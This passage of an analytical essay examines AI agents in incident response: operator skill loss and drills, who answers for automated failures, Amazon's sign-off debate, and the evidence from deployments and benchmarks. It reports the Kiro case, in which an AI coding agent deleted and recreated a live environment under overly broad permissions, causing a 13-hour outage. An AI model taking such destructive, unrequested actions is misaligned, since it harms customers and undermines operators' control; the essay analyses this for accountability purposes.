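Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The shop could give its engineers two of its 40 weekly server hangs. If an engineer takes ten minutes longer than the agent, this adds 20 minutes of degraded service a week, or about 17 hours a year, usually on one server out of 20. Each of the ten engineers would get about ten cases a year. Alternatively, the agent could act immediately while an engineer diagnoses the problem from the same data, without seeing the agent's answer. This wouldn't prolong the disruption for customers, but the engineer couldn't test an idea by trying it.

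Bainbridge recommended simulators where hands-on work is unrealistic, and Google's 2016 chapter also recommends regular drills. Kalache describes a simulated outage at an online shop, in which engineers investigate with monitoring tools while language models play the chief executive and customer support. Kalache compares this to the training of US airline captains, who must complete recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months. Modern turbine engines shut down in flight less than once in 100,000 hours, so many pilots will experience a shutdown only in a simulator. Kalache's argument is based on this analogy and on experience of teaching, and it includes no results from operators. Kalache's employer, Rootly, has a partnership with the company that makes the incident simulator.

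How people practise may matter as much as how often. In *Context-Specific Instruction* (2025), novice programmers trained in debugging and were tested again after a three-week break. Those who practised without guidance slowed to 31 minutes per task, while two groups with some structured guidance took 25 and 22 minutes. The guided groups' improvement over the course could have been due to chance, so this is only weak evidence that drills need feedback and a method as well as a broken system to fix.

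Drills mainly take time. A two-hour exercise every month for ten engineers takes 240 hours a year, plus the work of designing the scenarios. A simple simulator can teach the basics of how a system behaves. Saved graphs and logs from an old incident might be enough for some practice in diagnosis, but engineers need a realistic copy of the system to learn fast, accurate responses. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge wanted training to cover general strategies. Bainbridge observed that it would be ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Designers of drills would make this mistake if they tested only whether engineers can follow a runbook.

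Handover notes can help an engineer catch up with the current situation, but they can't restore lost skill. AI Operator hands over its entire investigation history, but Long warns that checking an AI's "wall of text" during an incident takes much more effort than judging a brief remark from a colleague whose reliability is known. John Allspaw, also of Adaptive Capacity Labs, asks which events an AI leaves out when it builds a timeline. An omitted event could be the one that matters, particularly when the agent has already failed to find the cause.

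A useful note would therefore be short and start with what the agent has changed, since the engineer may need to undo it. It would then list the explanations ruled out, with links to the evidence, and the searches that failed. The full history could go underneath. Even a perfect note may not teach the engineer much about the system. Bainbridge cited memory research suggesting that people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning, and wondered how much operators would learn from displays that required no thought. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes that coding agents should help developers learn as they work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes some encouraging evidence from schools. In one experiment, unrestricted AI help lowered pupils' later unaided scores in mathematics, but a tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the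 harm.

A company has to test its engineers without the agent to find out whether they could take over, because results achieved with AI can be misleading. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's speed at logic puzzles with AI overestimated their performance after it was removed. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that two people can produce the same work with AI but differ in the skill they have acquired, depending on whether AI replaced their practice or added to it. Yao's results suggest that tests taken without AI can reveal this difference. The company could time its engineers on a simulated outage twice a year and watch for a decline.

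Some failures happen too fast for even a well-trained engineer to handle. Bainbridge advised relying on an automatic response for failures that develop within seconds, and not building the process at all if no reliable response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Engineers have more options when a failure is slower, especially if the process can stop safely. An aircraft in flight has to be stabilised, but an online shop can stop taking payments and show customers an apology while an engineer works out what has happened.

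## Who answers for a wrong automated action

Suppose an agent drains one of the online shop's data centres at the evening peak, and the others fail under the extra traffic. The drain was a cause of the outage. The engineers who set the agent's limits were responsible for preventing it, because they could have required a capacity check and it was their job to do so. The shop has to account for the outage afterwards by explaining what happened, compensating any customers it owes, and changing the system.

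An outage usually has several causes, each necessary for it to happen. People are responsible for preventing an outage only if they have both a duty to prevent it and the power to do so, so being on call during a drain doesn't by itself make an engineer responsible for it. People can be held accountable for a failure they neither caused nor could have stopped, as when a chief executive apologises. An agent can cause an outage, but it can't compensate anyone or lose its job, and somebody still has to check any explanation it writes.

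### Two failures of ordinary automation

Google's automation erased a storage cluster that held several petabytes of data in Bigtable, the company's large-scale database. Engineers had left the machines' first disks unused to reduce delays, and the automation wrongly treated this as a sign that the machines were empty.

The disk setting and the program's assumption caused harm only in combination. The program's developers were probably better placed to prevent the loss, since they could have made the program check for data directly. Google concludes that engineers must be careful about letting automation rely on implicit "safety" signals, facts that are usually true when an action is safe but that nobody created to indicate safety.

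The second failure affected customers. On 2 June 2019, maintenance software at Google stopped the programs that control its network in several places at once. The maintenance was meant for one physical location, but the software's list of programs to stop included groups that also controlled the network elsewhere (Google Cloud, 2019). The network ran normally for several minutes without its control programs, then lost much of its capacity. Google's cloud machines in four regions became unreachable, and the disruption lasted between 3 hours 19 minutes and 4 hours 25 minutes.

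Engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their debugging tools had to compete for bandwidth on the congested network. They did not find the cause and halt the software until 76 minutes after the maintenance began. Google's report gives a remedy for most of what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Google's planned remedy |
|---|---|
| Two settings allowed maintenance to stop the network's control programs | Make those programs reject this kind of maintenance |
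| A bug let the maintenance software stop groups in different places at once | Keep the software off until it has safeguards, and block such requests whatever their origin |
| The control programs' configuration was lost when they all stopped | Store it so that it survives a complete stop |
| The network could run for only a few minutes without control | Extend that period |
| Debugging tools depended on the failing network | Review and test the tools against such failures |

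The report calls the two settings "normally-benign" and names no engineer. Google Cloud had already published a first-person apology the day after the outage. In it, the company attributed the outage to a configuration change that was meant for a few servers in one region but reached many more. The report, published four days after the outage, described the bug and the two settings. A company may therefore have to apologise before it fully understands the cause.

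### The Kiro incident

In mid-December 2025, an AI agent was involved in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The two public accounts of the outage come from a newspaper's unnamed sources and from the company.

The Financial Times published *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* in February 2026. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool that customers use to examine their AWS costs. Employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which a change like this would normally require. Employees also described another recent outage involving an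 Amazon AI tool. A senior employee said engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

In a public statement, Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the misconfigured role, the set of permissions in use, could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. It told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

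The accounts overlap more than the dispute suggests. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" without giving its length, and doesn't mention the deletion in its statement. The accounts conflict more directly over the other outage. Amazon told the newspaper that "in both instances" the cause was user error, and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second event affected only an internal system. Amazon has a commercial interest because it sells subscriptions to Kiro, as Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* points out. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, so readers can't judge what interests they might have.

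### Whether a permission mistake excuses the agent

Amazon's argument is partly right. Agents will sometimes choose badly, and access controls are supposed to keep a bad choice from doing harm. If Kiro had been given a narrower role, its attempt to delete the environment would presumably have failed with an error. An engineer or a script with the role Kiro had could also have deleted the environment.

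But this shows only that the permissions were one cause. The outage also wouldn't have happened if Kiro had had the same permissions but chosen a smaller repair, so calling it user error doesn't rule out AI error. If a human engineer with excessive permissions had deleted a live environment, good reviewers would ask how the engineer got those permissions and why deletion had seemed like the right remedy.

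It is harder to establish whether Kiro chose badly. Deleting and recreating an environment can be a sensible repair if nobody is using it and software can rebuild it in minutes, but it is a poor one for a live service that then stays down for 13 hours. Neither account explains what the engineers had asked Kiro to do, or whether it had access to information showing that customers depended on the environment. If it did, the deletion was an AI error in any ordinary sense; otherwise, more of the responsibility belongs to the people who gave it the task and the tools.

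Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That claim is about how often mistakes happen, so it could be true even if this choice was a mistake, or if an agent's mistakes do more damage than a person's.

Amazon also called the problem "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". But Zhao and colleagues define an agent's authority as the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. By that definition, an access setting that lets an agent delete a live environment without asking is a decision about its autonomy, even if nobody intended it as one.

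It is also unclear who the "user" was. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have configured the role or known how much it allowed. If Amazon's tools inherited their operators' permissions, as employees said, then whoever adopted that policy shared responsibility for preventing the outage. Google prohibits agents from holding their developers' standing credentials because a single bad prompt could bring down services worldwide, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. Agents get only the access they need, when they need it. Under that rule, Kiro would not have automatically acquired an engineer's excess permissions.

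Managers share some responsibility. The Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked their use closely. A company that presses its staff to use agents has a stronger duty to make that use safe. In October, Terkowitz (2026) published *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to Amazon's engineers that calls measures such as AI adoption "deeply flawed" and favors judging people by long-term outcomes. But it also says these measures have correlated well with results, and urges everyone to adopt AI as soon as possible.

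### What differs when the actor is an agent

In both the Bigtable and Kiro cases, software destroyed something it had permission to destroy. In the Bigtable case, somebody had written the rule that an unused first disk meant an empty machine, so engineers could find it, correct it and expect the program to behave differently afterwards. According to the newspaper, Kiro itself decided to delete the environment. Such a decision depends on the model, its instructions, the task and whatever the agent has read along the way, so there may be no faulty line to correct.

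Reviewers can instead recreate the situation in a test environment and run the agent many times. If it chooses deletion in 45 of 50 runs, its instructions or the information it receives probably make deletion look reasonable, and changing them may help. If it does so in only one run, a few clean runs after a change won't show that the problem is gone, and the team will have to rely more on limiting what the agent can do.

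It is fair to expect someone who writes a script to know what it will do in ordinary conditions. An engineer who deploys an agent can't predict each of its choices but can expect some to be bad. That engineer is therefore mainly responsible for limiting what the agent can do, while the agent's developer is responsible for making bad choices rarer. A company that both develops and uses the agent, as Amazon did, has both responsibilities. When an outside customer runs Kiro, calling a failure "user error" shifts the responsibility from Amazon to the customer.

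Agents aren't necessarily more dangerous than other automation. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 was far more serious than the Kiro incident, and the company blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget. The best protection can be the same for both. Google's plan after 2019 to block dangerous maintenance requests, whatever their origin, would work equally well against a request from an agent.

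### Amazon's sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week. During one, shoppers couldn't check out for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail systems, asked staff to attend a meeting about the outages. According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Treadwell wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted changes.

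Amazon denies introducing such a rule. It told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that these engineers do not need a senior colleague's sign-off, and in its own statement it calls reports of new approval requirements false. It also says in the statement that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says its systems then let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

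However, an internal document prepared for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The two versions alone don't show whether the deletion was a correction or an attempt to protect the company's AI programme.

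Later reports describe a different measure. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a temporary programme for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers. NDTV, relaying Business Insider, quotes Treadwell as promising "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. Amazon may have dropped the sign-off rule, replaced it with this programme, or never adopted it in the form the newspaper described. A 90-day programme that began in March would have ended in June, and it is unclear whether Amazon kept any of the extra checks.

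At the end of June, Hembree (2026) reported in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon's top security engineer considered human approval of an AI's actions a broken practice because people are inconsistent.

### Whether senior review can keep up

Google objects to reviewing every change partly because of the volume. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that human code review cannot scale linearly with the amount of code machines produce. Google had argued in 2016 that manually checking changes that affect its whole live environment becomes a waste of time well before it becomes impossible, because most of them are trivial or succeed with a simple restart and check. In Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, Zelesko says the pace at which the company changes its live systems is "increasing dramatically".

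Suppose a senior engineer signs off changes for five junior colleagues, who each make four a week, and a proper review takes 15 minutes. The reviews take five hours a week. If AI quadruples the number of changes, they take 20 hours, or half the working week. The senior engineer can then delay releases or read less carefully. If they read less carefully, their approval no longer shows that a change was properly reviewed, but they are still accountable for every change they signed. A company that wants senior engineers to be responsible for preventing failures has to give them the time to do it.

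Sign-off makes more sense if it covers only changes that could do great harm. Google also requires an engineer to approve risky actions, so its position is compatible with extra review for 335 critical systems. Its position is much harder to reconcile with reviewing every AI-assisted change a junior engineer makes, since a change to an internal test page would get the same review as a change to payments.

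Even a careful reviewer can miss serious faults. To prevent the retail incident, a senior engineer would have had to know that the wiki was outdated. Before the 2019 outage, a reviewer who saw either setting alone would probably have approved it. Amazon's remedy after the Kiro incident, "peer review for production access", may be a better use of reviewers' time if it means that a second engineer checks each grant of permission, because one review then limits every later action taken under that permission. If it means checking each change, it has the same problem of scale.

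### Blameless review of an agent

A blameless postmortem encourages people to describe their mistakes by assuring them they won't be punished for it. An agent doesn't need that assurance, but the engineer who ran it does, and so do the person who configured its role and whoever wrote the outdated wiki page. If they expect the company to announce "user error", they may be slower to report the next near miss. Amazon's internal reviews may be more careful than its press statements. The company says its Correction of Error process examines incidents to learn from them, whether or not they affected customers.

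People learn as little from a review that stops at "the AI chose wrongly" as from one that stops at "the engineer made a mistake", even if blaming the agent damages no one's career. Google's 2019 report is a better model because it also explains the conditions that let the failure happen and spread. A similar review of the Kiro incident would cover what task the engineers gave the agent and what information it had about the environment's users. It would also cover why the role allowed deletion, why deletion didn't need a second person's approval, and why recovery took 13 hours. Recovery time matters whether the agent or the engineer was at fault, because either mistake does much less harm when the service can be rebuilt in ten minutes.

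An engineer who attends a postmortem may act differently next time without further instruction, but an agent will probably behave the same way until somebody changes its model, instructions, tools, stored notes or permissions. Each remedy therefore needs a named person to carry it out. Naming someone is compatible with blameless review because it records who will do the work, not who was at fault.

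A provider is accountable to its customers whatever the review finds. After the 2019 outage, Google Cloud invited customers to claim credits if its service had fallen below the level promised in their agreements, and they didn't have to show whether a person or a program was to blame.

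## What deployments have achieved

Published results for AI in operations range from a 10% cut in the time to mitigate an incident to a 122-fold cut in the time to resolve one. The figures are hard to compare because companies counted different incidents. Few companies had a control group of similar incidents that engineers handled the old way over the same period.

### Google's assistants

The 10% figure comes from Google's incident hypotheses. When an engineer declares an incident, a language model combines monitoring data, logs, playbooks and similar past incidents into one likely cause, and suggests how to check it. Google measured the effect with an A/B test, which compared incidents with and without the hypotheses over the same period. A quiet month or a better monitoring tool would have affected both groups, so the hypotheses probably caused the difference. The gain is modest, but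 the software only gave advice, and an engineer still had to check the cause and choose a mitigation.

Google's investigation dashboards collect the evidence about an incident on a single screen, using more than a hundred automatic checks that product teams have written for their own services. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report a larger cut in mean time to mitigate, about 44%, but they give this figure only for "supported incidents" and don't explain how Google measured it. If the dashboards supported 30% of incidents, for example, and these would otherwise take as long as the rest, the cut across all incidents would be about 13%, close to the figure for the hypotheses.

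Google's AI Operator, which acts alone on minor incidents and needs approval for critical ones, has run on thousands of incidents, but Google hasn't published the agent's effect on recovery time. The company's measured gains come from tools that inform engineers, so they don't show how much time an agent saves by acting alone.

### Malik's network

The 122-fold figure comes from Azure's network. Before the programme began, common categories of incident took an average of 10.2 hours to resolve. Eighteen months later, incidents that agents resolved alone took an average of 5 minutes, Malik reports. The agents resolved 96.6% of "qualified" incidents without human intervention, and their actions caused no serious outages (severity-1 or severity-2 incidents).

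This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Over the same 18 months, the organisation standardised its rules and restructured its alerts, which might have shortened incidents even without agents. The two averages also cover different incidents. When an agent stops without fixing a fault and an engineer spends a day on it, that day doesn't count towards the five-minute average.

Malik doesn't report how long the remaining incidents take, but some assumptions show how much they could matter.

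| Incidents counted | Assumption | Average time now | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that agents resolved | None; these are Malik's figures | 5 minutes | 122-fold |
| All qualified incidents | The other 3.4% still take 10.2 hours | about 26 minutes | 24-fold |
| All incidents | Half of all incidents don't qualify, and these also take 10.2 hours | about 5.3 hours | 1.9-fold |

Even in the last row, the total time that incidents stay open would fall by almost half, which would be a large achievement. Under these assumptions, extending the agents to more categories would add far more to the gain than making them faster. If the agents resolved their incidents instantly, the gain would still be about 1.9-fold. If three-quarters of incidents qualified and the agents worked at the same speed as before, it would be about 3.6-fold.

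The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. The 3.4% may be the hardest cases and take much longer than 10.2 hours, or engineers with fewer incidents to handle may now reach them sooner. The first row may also overstate the agents' gain if they resolve the incidents that were always easiest. If engineers used to fix those in one hour, the gain is 12-fold.

The strength of the safety evidence also depends on how many incidents the agents handled. If half of Azure's 3,000 daily incidents qualified, the agents would have resolved about 260,000 in six months. With no serious outages in that many independent incidents, the rule of three would put the rate of serious outages below about one in 88,000 incidents, with 95% confidence. That would be strong evidence that the agents rarely cause serious outages. To judge whether they are safer than engineers, we would also need to know how often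 engineers caused serious outages while fixing the same faults, which Malik doesn't report.

### Grading the evidence

Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for operations systems by the most demanding test that somebody has reported.

| Grade | Kind of evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design that nobody has tested | At most, that the design is feasible |
| E1 | A benchmark, including one with injected faults | Which system is more accurate on that benchmark |
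| E2 | Replay of past production incidents | Accuracy on realistic incidents, with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3 | A user study, shadow mode or deployment in production | That people use the system |
| E4 | A controlled trial in production that measures recovery and harmful effects | Whether outcomes improved |

Deployment alone qualifies only as E3, because a company could run an agent on thousands of incidents a day and still not know whether its customers are better off.

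Only two of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited can change a live system, and neither has E4 evidence. One of them, Nissist, follows troubleshooting guides, carries out the steps for which it has tools and leaves the rest to the engineer. The best evidence for it is a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. The other, STRATUS, can undo its own changes and is designed never to leave a service in a worse state than before. That guarantee holds only if nothing else is changing the service and the undo works perfectly. Researchers have tested STRATUS only on benchmarks.

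None of the 22 systems was tested with a human approving each action before the agent carried it out, although many companies treat that as the normal step before autonomy. Zhao and colleagues also observe that the evidence gets weaker as agents are given more authority. Unlike a replay, a controlled trial of an agent's actions exposes real customers to its mistakes.

The audit covers research published up to August 2026 and excludes pure marketing claims. It doesn't include AI Operator or Malik's agents. By its definitions, Malik's results would probably count as E3, since they come from a real deployment without a control group. Google's test of hypotheses is closer to E4, but it tested advice, and Google reports only the time saved and no harmful effects.

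### Narya, a controlled test of automatic repairs

The only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found is for Narya, an older Azure system without a language model. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked. Azure's customers rent virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical one. Narya predicted which physical machines were about to fail and chose a response for each. It could move the virtual machines elsewhere, restart the underlying software, stop placing new virtual machines on that physical machine, or do nothing.

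Azure had applied one fixed plan to every machine predicted to fail, so its engineers could not tell what a different action would have achieved. Narya randomly assigned different actions to these machines and counted how often customers' virtual machines were interrupted over the following days or weeks. When one action was clearly better, Narya applied it to all machines with that type of predicted failure. Later experiments gradually assigned more machines to the action that was doing best, but kept trying the others in case conditions changed.

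Several details made the comparison fair. A machine that Narya flagged twice in an experiment got the same action both times, because its second fault was probably related to its first. The count of interruptions started when Narya chose an action, even if the action came hours later, so interruptions during the delay counted against a slow action. When an action moved virtual machines, any interruptions at their new location also counted against it.

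Across nine experiments in March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions by about 26% compared with the fixed plan. The figure covers only the hardware failures that Narya targeted. Knowing the best action from the start would have reduced interruptions by about 35%.

The experiments also contradicted what engineers expected. After one type of disk error, 85% of machines failed within a week, so moving the virtual machines away seemed an obvious remedy. At first it made no clear difference, because many machines failed before the move could finish. A benefit of about 28% emerged only after months of testing, mostly because Narya had stopped placing new virtual machines on failing machines. Restarting the software had looked promising in offline tests for the same error, but it worked on none of the 51 machines where Narya tried it.

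In July 2020, a firmware update caused one rule to flag many healthy machines. The old plan would have disrupted those machines, so Narya's advantage over it suddenly grew. Engineers still relying on the old plan would probably have corrected it, so Levy and colleagues assumed that correction in their baseline and published a lower figure for Narya's advantage. Malik's comparison raises a similar question, because Azure's network engineers might also have improved their old process over 18 months.

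*Deoxys* (2024), a later system for repairing cloud machines, learns from past data instead. Its developers object that methods like Narya's must learn on the live system, and that performance can get worse while they do. The objection is valid, since some customers receive the worse action during the test. But nobody knows in advance which action is worse, and the failed restarts show that offline results can be wrong. Narya's experiments typically took about a month to identify the best action, though one took 140 days.

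Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* describes a successor to Narya that has combined prediction and repair since 2024. Microsoft reports that the system cut reboots by a further 36% or more.

An online shop could use the same method by randomly assigning each hung web server to the agent or to an engineer. It would measure repair time from the alert and count each hang in the group that first received it. If the agent gave up and an engineer finished the repair, the full time would still be recorded in the agent's group, which avoids the selection problem in Malik's average.

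The number of incidents limits what such a trial can detect. Suppose repair times vary so widely that their standard deviation equals their average. The shop would then need about 3,100 hangs, or a year and a half at 40 a week, for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement at the usual 5% significance level. It would need only about 130 hangs, or just over three weeks, to detect a halving of repair time. Google has enough incidents to measure a small benefit from an assistant, but most companies could confirm only a large one.

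### Benchmarks

Benchmark scores have risen much faster than evidence from production has accumulated. On 15 October 2026, Rachleff and colleagues announced that Devin Oncall, the on-call version of Cognition's agent, had scored 100% on SREGym-Lite. For each of the benchmark's 17 faults, an agent must identify the cause and repair the system in the same attempt. Cognition ran the evaluation itself, but the public leaderboard also showed 100% for a competitor, CloudThinker, using the same model, GPT-6 Astra.

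In Cognition's chart, the best score for each model rises from 45.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 100%, and all the models became available between July and October. Part of that rise may come from the software around the models, because Claude Sonnet 5 scored 45.1% in Claude Code, a general coding agent, while both of Cognition's perfect scores came from Devin Oncall. Two products have now reached 100%, so the benchmark can no longer show which of them is better. Rachleff and colleagues also say that real investigations are harder, because they involve old, convoluted systems and enormous amounts of monitoring data.

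ORCA-bench is broader, with 1,079 on-call tasks on a single live system. Zhao and colleagues, writing in or after August 2026, report that agents invented causes in up to 40% of its cases. This is compatible with Devin's score, because ORCA-bench tests diagnosis on many more tasks and its published results may not describe the models that appeared in the autumn. Giving agents access to the source code changed every measure on ORCA-bench, so scores depend on what an agent can see as well as how well it reasons.

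Benchmark problems also tend to be tidier than real ones. Alex Palcuie, an engineer who keeps Claude running at Anthropic, made this criticism in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London in March 2026. Asked whether Claude fixes Anthropic's incidents, Palcuie said no and noted that the company was still hiring reliability engineers.

Palcuie's main example involves a cache, where the servers that run Claude store intermediate results so that they don't have to process a whole conversation again for every new word. If the cache fails, they have to reprocess many prompts at once, so the number of requests roughly doubles just as errors appear. Each time Claude saw the graph of requests, it concluded that traffic had grown and that Anthropic needed more servers, when the right response was to repair the cache. Palcuie had corrected this mistake six or seven times. A written note could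 prevent it in that case, but Claude still confused correlation with cause in others. Palcuie warned that new colleagues would readily believe the wrong explanation.

The same talk describes a success from New Year's Eve, when Palcuie asked Claude to look into some server errors. Claude found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts. It traced these to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period and concluded that the real problem was fraud. Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug. Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at gathering evidence but unreliable at working out what caused an incident.

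These are one engineer's experiences, and the models have improved since March, but the weakness hadn't disappeared by October. Cognition's second agent, which reviews Devin's investigations, checks specifically for correlation mistaken for causation. It treats a release just before an outage as a possible cause to investigate.

### Deployments since the audit

Several companies have described newer deployments in articles about their own products. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, probably from about September 2026, an engineer describes Claude as the first responder when the company's systems for testing and releasing code fail. Claude delivers its first analysis in a median of 14 minutes, and in the quickest cases it has named the cause within four. The fix it proposes is most often a code change, which the on-call engineer reviews and releases. A separate agent, working with the engineer's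 permissions, can gradually turn new features on or off.

This is a considerable change from Palcuie's "no" about six months earlier, but the two accounts concern different systems. A failed test delays Anthropic's developers, whereas a failure in the servers that run Claude affects customers immediately. The 14 minutes is also the time Claude takes to offer an explanation. Anthropic doesn't compare this with how long engineers took, or report whether incidents now end sooner.

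Devin Oncall has more authority at some companies. At Reducto, it often fixes medium-severity problems itself, and the chief technology officer says engineers mostly no longer get paged. At the investment platform AngelList, it handled half of incidents from start to finish and identified the cause 3.5 times as often as the company's previous tool. Rachleff and colleagues don't say how many incidents either AngelList figure is based on. They also don't say whether the two tools investigated the same incidents, so Devin Oncall may have had easier cases. Because the comparison is with another AI tool, it doesn't show how AngelList's engineers would have done alone.

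The newest product is NeuBird AI's Incident Command, which puts an agent in charge of coordinating incident response. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports its launch in early December. NeuBird AI's president said that a large technology company used to take a week to roll out a security patch, and that the agent could reduce this to seconds. The president added that the agent follows each customer's own approval rules. If those rules require a person to read and approve the patch, the rollout will take longer than a few seconds.
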